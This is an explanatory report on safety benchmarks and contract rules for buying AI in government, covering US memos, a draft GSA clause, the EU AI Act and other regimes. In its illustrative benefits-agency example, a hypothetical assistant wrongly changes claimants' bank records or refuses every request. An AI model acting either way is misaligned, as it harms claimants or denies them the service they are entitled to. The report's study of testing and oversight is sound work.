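# Safety benchmarks for open-ended and adaptive AI in government procurement

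## What is a safety benchmark, and where does it enter a government purchase?

A safety benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, a procedure for running them and a scoring rule. Testers use it to measure how often and how badly an AI system causes harm. In October 2026, for example, the AI company Scale published DualChem, which should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI, formerly CAISI, is the AI testing centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

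Governments need such tests because they buy AI systems whose uses they cannot list in advance and whose behaviour changes after the purchase. Most of these systems have no common safety test with both a pass mark and a consequence in the contract. A bad purchase can do great damage even when the technology is simple. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS, an automated system in Michigan, wrongly accused over 34,000 people of unemployment fraud. People went bankrupt and lost their homes (Burtell and Toner, 2024, *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*).

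In this invented example of what a buyer faces today, a benefits agency buys an assistant that answers claimants' questions, reads their files and can change their records. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as databases or web forms. All figures about the agency are illustrative arithmetic, not real data.

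### The parts of a benchmark

Burtell and Toner compare testing AI to testing drinking water. Regulators have to know what can make water unsafe, how to detect it, and what result they will accept. The US Environmental Protection Agency lists detection methods and an acceptable concentration for each contaminant. A buyer of AI needs the same information about harmful behaviour, and the parts of a benchmark supply it.

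The tasks consist of test items, each a single question or problem. One item for the benefits assistant might be a message from a man who claims to be his sister's carer and asks for the date of her next payment. The assistant should check his authority before it answers. Testers may keep some items, called held-back items, secret from vendors so that nobody can train a system on them.

The test protocol contains the rules for running the items: the settings, the number of runs, the tools allowed and the scoring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines a trial as one attempt at one item. Testers often run several trials per item because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. The harness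 is the software that runs the model through the test and manages its context and tools. The protocol must also specify the system under test, meaning the exact model version, instructions, filters, data sources, tools and permissions. An assistant that can only read the claims database is a different system under test from one that can write to it, even if both contain the same model.

A scoring rule turns what happened in each trial into a result. Sometimes a program can apply the rule, for example by checking whether the bank details in a dummy record have changed. Where many answers would be acceptable, graders need a rubric, a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. The grader may be a person or another language model. If it is a model, the international guide recommends checking its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Safety scoring also needs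 severity levels, defined classes of harm from trivial to irreversible, because disclosing a claimant's address to a violent former partner should count as a worse failure than a clumsy reply.

A researcher can publish a benchmark with no more than this, but a buyer who wants to pass or fail a product also needs a threshold, which is the failure rate above which a system does not pass at a given severity level. Suppose the benefits agency runs 2,000 items five times each, and 20 of the 10,000 trials end in an unauthorised change to a record, a failure rate of 0.2%. To estimate how many such changes would occur in service, the agency needs a use profile, which describes who will use the system, for what, how often and under what conditions. If the system handles a million conversations a year, one in twenty involves a request to change a record, and the test items resemble those requests,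 a rate of 0.2% implies 100 unauthorised changes a year. If every conversation involved such a request, the same rate would imply 2,000. Testing cannot settle whether 100 is tolerable, because that is a decision about claimants and money.

Organisations use testing terms differently. The international guide uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise, but notes that others often call a single test a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". Officials who compare two vendors' test reports therefore have to check what each vendor counted as an evaluation.

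### How safety tests differ from capability tests

Computer science benchmarks began as measures of ability. A research community agreed on a fixed test set and a metric, then ranked systems by a single score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety benchmarks differ because they involve a judgement about harm, and harm depends on who uses a system and in what setting. The ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor, for instance, also makes it useful to someone with bad intentions. The paper compares two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2, but a safety assessor may judge it worse because it can produce dangerous output, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

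The benefits assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. A capability benchmark might count how many questions about benefit rules it answers correctly. An assistant that can also change a claimant's bank details in one conversation is more capable, but also more useful to a fraudster. A test that counted only wrongful actions would have the opposite flaw. An assistant that refused every request would do very well on it, because it would never alter a record wrongly, while claimants missed deadlines because nobody answered them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of agent tests, reports that 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks measured safety alone. A benefits agency would also want test items in which doing nothing counts as a failure.

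Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. A high score on a benefits law test is good evidence that an assistant knows the rules, but poor evidence about whether it will show one claimant's file to another claimant.

### Open-ended and adaptive systems

An open-ended system accepts requests, or takes actions, which the buyer cannot list in advance. A program that reads postcodes from scanned forms is not open-ended, because the agency knows every kind of input and output. Claimants will write to the assistant about a death, a prison release or a landlord's threat, often several at once, and its tools allow sequences of actions that no official wrote down. (The phrase "open-ended evaluation" in the testing literature means something else, namely a test with many possible correct responses.)

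An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after purchase. Learning is only one way for this to happen.

| Source of change | Example at the benefits agency | Who sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | The vendor retrains the model on clerks' corrections, and the assistant begins to leave out appeal deadlines as the clerks do | The vendor, with the agency's data |
| Vendor updates | The vendor replaces the model, its instructions or its filters | The vendor |
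| Stored memory | The assistant keeps a note that a woman may act for her brother, and relies on it after her authority has lapsed | Claimants and staff, through ordinary use |
| New data or tools | The agency connects the assistant to tax records | The agency |

The last column matters for the contract because a vendor will not readily accept a penalty for a failure that began with the agency's own new database. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider's configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that testers will struggle to detect from overall scores. A buyer therefore needs retest triggers, which are changes or events after which an earlier test result no longer counts.

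The benefits assistant is both open-ended and adaptive, but a product can have one property without the other. A general assistant with a frozen model, no memory and fixed data is open-ended but hardly adaptive. A fraud-scoring model that the vendor retrains every month is adaptive but not open-ended, because it outputs only a number.

### From requirement to renewal

Purchasing procedures differ between countries, but the stages follow much the same order. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets out the stages for the United States. It covers most federal agencies, but not the intelligence agencies or AI that forms part of a national security system.

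A purchase begins with a requirement, the agency's statement of what it needs. There is no product to test yet, but results from similar systems can show whether the requirement is realistic. The agency should also write the use profile and the severity levels at this stage. Vought requires agencies to identify reasonably foreseeable uses at this point, though for an open-ended system that list will inevitably be incomplete.

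The solicitation is the invitation to bid. If an agency names the benchmark, the protocol and the threshold in it, every vendor gets the same notice, and the agency can make a passing result a condition of entry. If the agency leaves them out, it will struggle to add a threshold later without a dispute.

Next the agency compares the offers. Vought instructs agencies to test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable". The effect of the test results depends on whether the agency sets a threshold. Suppose three vendors offer assistants to the benefits agency, and these make unauthorised changes in 0.02%, 0.2% and 1% of the relevant trials. If the agency sets a maximum of 0.1%, only the first vendor stays in the competition. If it awards points for safety instead, the third may still win on price.

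A test result from the competition binds the vendor after the award only if the contract includes it. The agency can attach the tested configuration and the threshold to the contract, so that the vendor must maintain that level of performance for the whole term. US agencies must also secure the right to evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter.

Acceptance is when the agency checks what was delivered. The assistant now runs with the agency's own files and permissions, so it may no longer be the system the agency tested in the competition. A failed test at this point could justify refusing delivery or withholding payment.

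The system then enters service, the stage Vought calls contract administration. Agencies that conduct independent evaluations must use data they have defined themselves, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system handles in live use. Vought encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or restore the old version if the new one falls short. After a bad result in service, the benefits agency might block an update, or stop the assistant from changing records while still letting it answer questions.

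At renewal, the agency extends the contract, reopens the competition or stops using the system. Vought advises agencies to set criteria for ending use where practicable, and mentions model performance as one possible signal. Comparing benchmark results over time helps only if the agency ran the same test each time. Otherwise, a lower score could mean either that the system got worse or that the test got harder.

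Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* that procurement rarely took performance and evaluation into account. They drew on background research, interviews with 11 US officials and two workshops, and offered the paper as a starting point for discussion. A Google Cloud grant supported the work, which predates most government buying of language models.

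### What "standardised" and "enforceable" each add

Different testers run a standardised benchmark with the same tasks, protocol and scoring, so their results are comparable. An ad hoc assessment, by contrast, is a one-off judgement of a product by methods chosen for that purchase. Comparable results are valuable because the choice of test can change which product ranks first. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that different benchmarks produced contradictory rankings. A vendor allowed to choose its own test can probably find one that favours its product.

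Burtell and Toner object to letting individual agencies or officials decide what level of performance is acceptable. They do not want one universal test either. A system that handles housing applications needs different standards from one that recognises wildlife in photographs. Autio and colleagues, who found no common legal standards for tolerable error, suggested that agencies could set their own levels. That is reasonable as a stopgap, but two benefits agencies could then hold the same product to different safety levels even if the risk to claimants were the same.

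Another option is to standardise the method and let organisations design their own tests. NIST's 2026 draft TEVV-Athlon Framework does this with a four-stage procedure for building evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Two agencies could follow the procedure faithfully and still get scores that they cannot compare.

A benchmark is enforceable when a law or contract sets a consequence for failing it, such as exclusion, withheld payment or termination. This depends little on the quality of the test. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, is standardised but not enforceable. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers submit models voluntarily, and NIST compares them by identical criteria on data that it keeps out of training. A vendor that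 expects a poor score can therefore stay away.

The reverse is also possible. The benefits agency could write 300 questions of its own and add a contract clause that lets it terminate if the assistant fails more than three. The clause would bind the vendor, but another agency could not compare the results with its own, and the 300 questions might be badly chosen.

### The Federation of American Scientists memo

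The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, published *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a memo about the US Department of Defense (DoD). Its central claim is that the department "lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended or adaptive use cases". In *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future*, Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt (2025) compiled a list for the federation that dates the memo 11 June 2025.

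The memo makes four recommendations. DoD should set up a benchmarking initiative with a central repository of tests and results, and add $10 million to an existing $10 million testing and research budget. It should benchmark products before it awards contracts, require vendors to take part, and have an internal team attack the systems to find weaknesses. It should test in simulated operational settings and keep testing after deployment. There is no consensus on how often to retest, so the department would first have to study that. Finally, it should measure how well people and AI systems perform together.

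One policy fellow wrote this memo during a six-month, part-time programme, and it contains more argument than evidence for its central claim. It has no survey of DoD contracts, no count of purchases made without a safety test and no inventory of the tests that the department runs. It does describe a pilot that DoD began with Scale in February 2024, so its complaint is that testing is narrow and vendor-led, not that there is none. An outsider could also have missed classified or internal tests. The memo recommends standard safety thresholds but doesn't specify a failure rate or a penalty for a vendor that exceeds one. The claim may well be right, but it is an informed opinion about one department.

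Since then, a 2026 executive order, EO 14409, has provided for a classified government benchmark, with a threshold, for AI models' cyber capabilities, though developers take part voluntarily, according to a fellow's memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. On the civilian side, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has joined NIST to evaluate AI tools before agencies use them. The two plan guidelines and checklists for other agencies, but FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman did not answer when asked what the scoring rubric would look like.

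## What do governments already require and test?

Governments have written many rules for buying AI. A few let a buyer end a contract because of how a system behaves, but almost none limit how often a system may cause harm.

In the United States, most of the rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing. Its memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, sets out the stages of a purchase described above. Eight months later, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-26-04, added duties for large language models. The Vanguard USA, a news site, reported that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates based on M-26-04. The site relied on a report by DefenseScoop and had not seen the templates.

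GSA has twice sought comment on a draft contract clause, 552.239-7001. It published the first version in March as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and a heavily revised version in June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

The table compares these texts with the EU's AI Act, the UK government's AI Playbook, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and IEEE 3119-2025, a procurement standard from the engineering association IEEE.

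| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it name a test? | Does it set a threshold? | Does it require retesting after a change? | Does it state a consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Most US federal agencies | No. Agencies test products where practicable | No | Partly. Agencies must secure a right to regular evaluation | Agencies write their own into the contract |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04 | The same agencies, when they buy language models | No. Agencies ask vendors for documents | No | No. Agencies consider asking for updated documents | Yes. Termination, if a vendor refuses to correct a violation |
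| Pentagon templates | Defense Department buyers | None reported | None reported | None reported | Contract wording to enforce M-26-04 |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Nobody while it is a draft; later, GSA contractors | No. The government uses its own unnamed benchmarks | No | No. Vendors give notice, and the government may test at any time | Yes, mainly for untruthful or partisan output |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems, once the duties apply | No | Yes, but the provider chooses it | Yes, after a substantial modification | Yes. Fines and removal from the market |
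| UK AI Playbook | Nobody. It is advice | No | No | Recommends monitoring | No |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | No. Departments test for unintended bias | No | Departments update their assessment | Yes, for the department |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Buyers that adopt it | No | No | Includes monitoring of the contract | No |

None of the US texts sets a maximum failure rate on a named benchmark, although only secondhand accounts of the Pentagon templates were available. The Federation of American Scientists complained only about the Defense Department, but its complaint applies equally to civilian purchasing.

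In the United States, binding rules generally set no thresholds, and technical guidance is not binding. Two cases do not fit this pattern. The AI Act requires providers to test against thresholds but lets them choose the numbers. The cyber benchmark under EO 14409 is to have a threshold, but developers are free to ignore it.

### What M-26-04 asks of vendors

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids it to manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Memo M-26-04 requires every solicitation for a language model since 11 December 2025 to include contractual requirements on these principles, and says agencies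 should add such requirements to older contracts before extending them.

Most of the duties concern paperwork. An agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's own summary of training, known risks and often benchmark scores
- guidance for users
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles.

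Vought calls this list the minimum threshold for transparency. The threshold is a set of required documents, not a limit on failure rates, so a vendor could meet it with a card that reports poor scores. The agency would still be free to buy from someone else.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask the vendor for more evidence, and M-26-04 mentions public-facing systems as a case where it may need to. The benefits agency could request the results of the vendor's bias tests and the method behind them, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. It could also ask for benchmark scores on honesty or on accuracy when a question is ambiguous, which filters the vendor applies, and whether a reseller has altered the model. But all of this evidence comes from the vendor, and the memorandum does not require two vendors to report the same benchmark. If one bidder offers an honesty score and the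 other an accuracy score, the agency cannot use those scores to compare the bidders.

The principles also leave out much of what can go wrong in a benefits office. If the assistant tells a woman she has 60 days to appeal when she has 30, the agency could reasonably treat that as a violation, because it is an untruthful answer to a factual question. But if the assistant changes her bank details at her former husband's request, every sentence in the conversation may be true and politically neutral. The agency would then have to rely on M-25-22 and whatever safety terms it had written into the contract.

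Under M-26-04, agencies should identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to take corrective action. This condition is narrow, because a vendor that keeps issuing fixes that don't work has not obviously refused.

Vought's memo M-26-04 does not cover the development of tests for general government use, so it neither creates a common benchmark nor stops another body from creating one. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the OMB director decides otherwise, so a three-year contract signed today would outlast it. Agencies have already based their own rules on it. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) made the memo's requirements mandatory across the department, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

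### The Pentagon's own instructions

The Defense Department has ordered AI benchmarks, though not for safety. In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary procurement criterion. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes this order and a second one to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

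The deadline for the objectivity benchmarks was in the spring. The Vanguard USA, relaying DefenseScoop's account, reports that the templates that followed in October have three parts: a form on which the office that needs the system picks its transparency requirements, standard wording that tells bidders which documents to supply, and wording for the contract's statement of work. The templates do not include a test. John Tenaglia, the official who signed the covering memo, said that the language is adaptable but compliance is mandatory. Every buyer must therefore address the principles, but the requirements may differ from one buyer to another.

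The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the January memorandum treats test and evaluation as one of several "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive, and that "model objectivity" has no definition. If that reading is right, the department has made an undefined property a main ground for choosing a product while making ordinary testing easier to skip. A safety benchmark for defence purchases would need protection from the same waiver, or programmes in a hurry could drop it.

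### The GSA clause in March and June 2026

GSA's draft clause goes further than anything from OMB because it gives the government a contractual right to test. Contractors objected strongly to the March draft, and GSA changed much of it. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the two versions for the law firm Jenner & Block. The main differences that affect testing are these:

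| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities, starting with GSA's Multiple Award Schedule | All GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data, with two exceptions |
| Vendor's own usage policies | The system may not refuse a request because of them | GSA removed this ban |
| Unbiased AI Principles | The vendor makes "commercial efforts" to meet them | The vendor must ensure that the model meets them |
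| Government testing | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The same |
| Disclosure of benchmarks | Never required | Required when the government acts against a vendor over biased AI |
| Cost of removing the system after termination | The vendor pays reasonable costs | The vendor pays up to a cap, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem |

The GSA draft of March gives the government a broad right to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That means the full system, with its instructions, filters and tools, rather than the bare model tested for a developer's published scores. The draft lists safety as one of the subjects for assessment, along with bias, truthfulness and unsolicited ideological content. The vendor must provide interfaces that let the government run its benchmarks automatically on the live system. Parties to an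 individual order could renegotiate the paragraphs on data, privacy and change notices, but not the paragraph on testing.

With such a clause in its contract, the benefits agency could send its 2,000 test items to the assistant on any night without warning the vendor. But on a live system, testing whether the assistant will change a bank account could change a real claimant's account. To prevent this, the vendor and the agency would have to set up dummy records in the production database, a step the March draft does not mention.

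It is less certain how prominent safety remains in June. The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) describes the June right as covering bias, truthfulness and ideological content "among other things", which leaves room for safety tests but doesn't name them.

GSA's removal of the ban on refusals also matters for safety. The March draft let the government test a system for safety while forbidding it to refuse requests because of its vendor's discretionary policies. If a vendor's privacy filter stopped the assistant from reading out a claimant's address, for example, the refusal might pass a safety test, but the contracting officer, who manages the contract, might treat it as a breach. The vendor could avoid this conflict only if the agency's own instructions also required the refusal. The June version limits the government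 to the model's commercially available functions, which makes the problem less likely.

The June scope excludes models built into common commercial products, such as word processors, and models whose function is incidental to the main purpose of the purchase. The clause would cover an assistant that the benefits agency bought on its own. If the assistant came as an extra with a new case-management system, the vendor could argue that the language model was incidental and that the clause, including the right to test, did not apply. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that nobody has defined "incidental". Contractors want the exceptions widened to all commercial software with built-in AI.

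#### Changes to the system

The clause requires notice of changes but no new test. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026) quotes the June text, under which a vendor must give 30 days' notice before it replaces or materially changes a model. If the vendor discovers that a change has weakened safety guardrails, increased bias or made answers less truthful, it must report this within seven days. The report must describe the change, its purpose and the evaluation approach.

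Seven days is a long time for a busy service. The benefits assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a year, or about 19,000 a week. If one in twenty involves a request to change a record, the assistant would deal with about 960 such requests between the vendor's discovery and the deadline for telling the agency. It would also deal with requests before the discovery, and the clause cannot limit how long that period lasts.

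Under the March draft, vendors would make a reasonable effort to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. The benefits agency could use that time to test both versions on the same items, and refuse to move its claimants if the new one did worse. However, the draft doesn't state that the agency may keep the old model in that case.

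The Coalition, whose members sell to the government, objects that most contractors could not give proper notice because they build on other companies' models and may learn about a change after it has happened. This is a fair description of the market, so the agency's own repeated tests may be the only dependable way to notice that an assistant has changed.

#### What follows from a bad result

The clause sets no pass mark, and its heaviest consequence applies only to breaches of the Unbiased AI Principles. In the March draft, if the government terminated a contract over such a breach, the vendor had to pay for removing the system. After a failed safety test, the government could take the milder step of suspending use of the system until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues". This power would be useful to an agency whose assistant had begun to change the wrong records, but the draft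 does not define how bad the performance has to be.

In the June version, the vendor owes removal costs only if it fails to correct a violation after specific written notice. The contracting officer caps these costs at a percentage of the contract's value. On a hypothetical $10 million contract, one officer could set the cap at 2% and another at 20%, so the same failure would cost the vendor at most $200,000 at one agency and $2 million at another. Crowell & Moring considers the notice and the cap real improvements in fairness to contractors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says the clause still sets no deadline for the correction, and proposes 30 or 60 days.

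Critics with very different interests have attacked the standard's vagueness. The Coalition calls "neutral" and "nonpartisan" subjective and untestable, and asks for objective criteria or an established evaluation framework. ACT (2026), a trade association for software developers, fears arbitrary terminations. EPIC, a privacy organisation, warned with its partners that undefined requirements give officials wide discretion, which an administration could use to put political pressure on developers. It wants GSA to keep the privacy and security protections and drop the unbiased-AI provisions. The trade groups have a commercial reason to resist any test that could lose them a contract, but EPIC raises nearly the same objection without that reason.

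It is harder to judge whether the benchmarks should be secret. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, argues that companies cannot build a product to a specification they have never seen, and that many lack the automated testing tools the clause demands. It prefers widely accepted public benchmarks, and points out that M-25-22 tells agencies to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because vendors can train a system on published ones. But that reason applies only to the questions. GSA could still publish the harms it measures, the test protocol and the threshold. As drafted, the clause lets GSA withhold all of these from vendors until it takes action against one of them.

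It is also unclear whether the clause can bind the company that built the model. GSA's June draft divides suppliers into four roles: the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures it and the provider that delivers the finished service. Each role has its own supplementary clause, which the main contractor must pass on or obtain a statement of compliance. Contractors say that large developers do not negotiate such terms. The Business Software Alliance also cites a 2025 defence law that will bar the Pentagon from imposing on commercial subcontractors any clause that is not on an official list. The alliance argues that once the list exists, the same GSA contract could bind a model developer on orders from civilian agencies but not on orders from the Pentagon.

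#### Status

The clause was still a non-binding proposal when comments closed on 3 August 2026. GSA said the June notice was meant to gather views before further action, which could be a formal rulemaking or a deviation, an authorised departure from the existing acquisition rules. Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add the clause to existing Multiple Award Schedule contracts in bulk, through an update called Refresh 32. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* advises contractors that, despite the clause's narrower title, many provisions still control the AI system itself as well as the data in it. Buyers who want a right to test in the meantime can copy the public March wording into their own contracts.

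### Test programmes without a pass mark

GSA will need its own benchmarks if it uses the right it has drafted. In March 2026 it announced an agreement with NIST's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre is to help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The work supports USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try different models before they commit to one.

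Testing in real workflows would be valuable for the benefits agency, because general chemistry or coding benchmarks don't cover carers, appeals or bank details. But the announcement only described plans, and GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it would publish the assessments. The agreement also requires nothing of vendors, and agencies don't have to follow the guidelines and checklists it is expected to produce.

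NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, the standardised but voluntary programme described earlier, gives buyers results on unseen data that they can compare across developers, which GSA's clause does not. But developers submit only models, while an agency buys a model together with instructions, filters, files and permissions. NIST cannot compel developers to take part, but an agency could accept bids only for models that have taken part.

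The Pentagon's "Mystic Depot" call seeks both a harness and benchmarks. A shared harness would be useful even before anyone agrees on a threshold. If programme offices test the same model with different software, tools and time limits, their scores will differ for reasons unrelated to safety. But the call is an early step, because an office with a finished harness would still have to decide which failure rate to accept and write it into its contracts.

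NIST also publishes voluntary guidance on how to run such tests, including AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks for language models.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the strongest example of a binding law that requires thresholds. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. This definition would probably cover an assistant that can stop a payment, but probably not one that only explains the rules.

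The Act lets the provider set the thresholds, and for most public-sector uses on the high-risk list the provider also checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. One company could accept one unauthorised change in 100 and another could accept one in 10,000, and both could claim to have tested against a threshold they had set in advance. A market authority might challenge the laxer threshold as unsuited to the purpose, but it would have no official figure to compare it with.

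The Act is more exact about adaptive systems than any of the US texts. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the legal requirements. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exception spares providers a new assessment after every small adjustment, but only if they can predict what the system will learn. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

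The duties are not yet binding, and the EU has postponed them beyond their original date of August 2026. The European standards bodies have not finished the technical standards that should explain how to meet them. Those standards could set common methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, and perhaps make the providers' thresholds comparable.

Public buyers in Europe can set requirements by contract before the postponed rules of the EU AI Act apply. A community of procurement experts supported by the European Commission has published model contract clauses, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The clauses follow the structure of the Act but take effect as soon as both parties sign the contract. The parties fill in the required levels of accuracy and robustness themselves. A benefits agency in an EU country could write in a maximum of 0.1% unauthorised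 changes today, which would be a firmer obligation than the postponed law would provide. Another agency could use the same clauses with a different number or a vague phrase.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

The UK relies mostly on advice. In its 2025 AI Playbook, the government advises departments to test systems before using them and to keep monitoring them, but it sets no common test or pass mark. Central departments do have to publish records of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. These records show that a tool, such as a benefits assistant, exists and what it is for, but they do not commit anyone to a failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the best-equipped government testing bodies, but it studies the most advanced models for serious risks and does not approve products for public buyers.

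Canada has binding rules that apply to the department rather than the vendor. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects and the safeguards around it. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and human involvement in the final decision. Departments must also test for unintended bias before launch and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

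Canada's score has official cut-off points, but it measures how much harm a system could cause, not how often it causes harm. Two benefits assistants with identical purposes and safeguards would get the same result even if one changed the wrong record ten times as often. The method would still be useful alongside a benchmark, because a government could set a stricter benchmark threshold for each higher impact level.

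Singapore has gone furthest in providing free testing tools. Its AI Verify Foundation publishes Project Moonshot, open-source software that developers and buyers can use to run benchmarks and simulated attacks on applications built around a language model. Its use is voluntary. Starting with it could save a small agency with no testing staff months of work, but the agency would have to choose its own test items for benefit claims and its own threshold.

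### IEEE 3119-2025

IEEE 3119-2025 sets out a standard process for agencies buying AI or automated decision systems, from defining the problem and writing the solicitation to evaluating the vendor and the product, agreeing the contract and monitoring it afterwards. This helps agencies work out what their assistant is for, which no benchmark can do for them. An agency that has not done so cannot write a use profile, and without one it cannot tell whether wrong changes in 0.2% of trials would mean 100 a year or 2,000.

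The standard is voluntary and contains no test items or failure rates for any particular kind of system. A government could make it compulsory through its purchasing rules. Officials would then have to ask every vendor for evidence about risk at the same points in the purchase, but they would still need a test that produces that evidence.

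## How do ad hoc assessments mislead buyers?

Because the rules let each agency choose its own tests, officials often rely on evidence that is easy to get, such as vendor questionnaires, demonstrations, published scores and short pilots. All of these can be useful, but each tends to mislead in a different way.

### Vendor questionnaires

A questionnaire records what a vendor chooses to disclose, which may have little to do with how its product behaves. Much of the evidence comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies that share tools for managing AI. Its AI FactSheet asks vendors 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organisations use it. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed FactSheets, but it checks them mainly for completeness rather than technical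 quality or accuracy.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, and settled disagreements by discussion. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a low score does not mean the product is unsafe.

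| Subject | What the 39 FactSheets contained |
|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 received the top score |
| Training data | 22 received the lowest score and 10 the middle one |
| Performance results | 21 gave none. Of these, 18 mentioned a measure but no number |
| Method behind the results | None gave enough detail for the top score |
| Test data | No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset |

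Vendors explained what their products were for, but wrote little about how well they worked. When they gave a figure, a buyer could rarely interpret it. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another, asked about performance, said its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. If the benefits agency received that answer, it would learn how much time its clerks might save, but not whether the assistant changes the wrong records.

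Two answers about office chatbots show how a form can put the more candid vendor at a disadvantage. One vendor wrote that its system had "high accuracy" in internal tests and customer feedback. The other reported a precision of 79.5%, against a target of 90%. The second answer is more informative, and the researchers scored it higher, but a busy official might prefer the first because 79.5% looks like an admission of weakness.

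Vendors gave the researchers several reasons for writing so little. They expect anything they send to a government to become public under freedom of information laws, and fear that competitors will read it. Some see the form mainly as advertising. Many also build on another company's model and do not know what that company trained it on. A compulsory form would not solve this last problem, because vendors cannot disclose what they do not know. But they can test their own finished products, so missing performance results are harder to excuse than missing information about training data.

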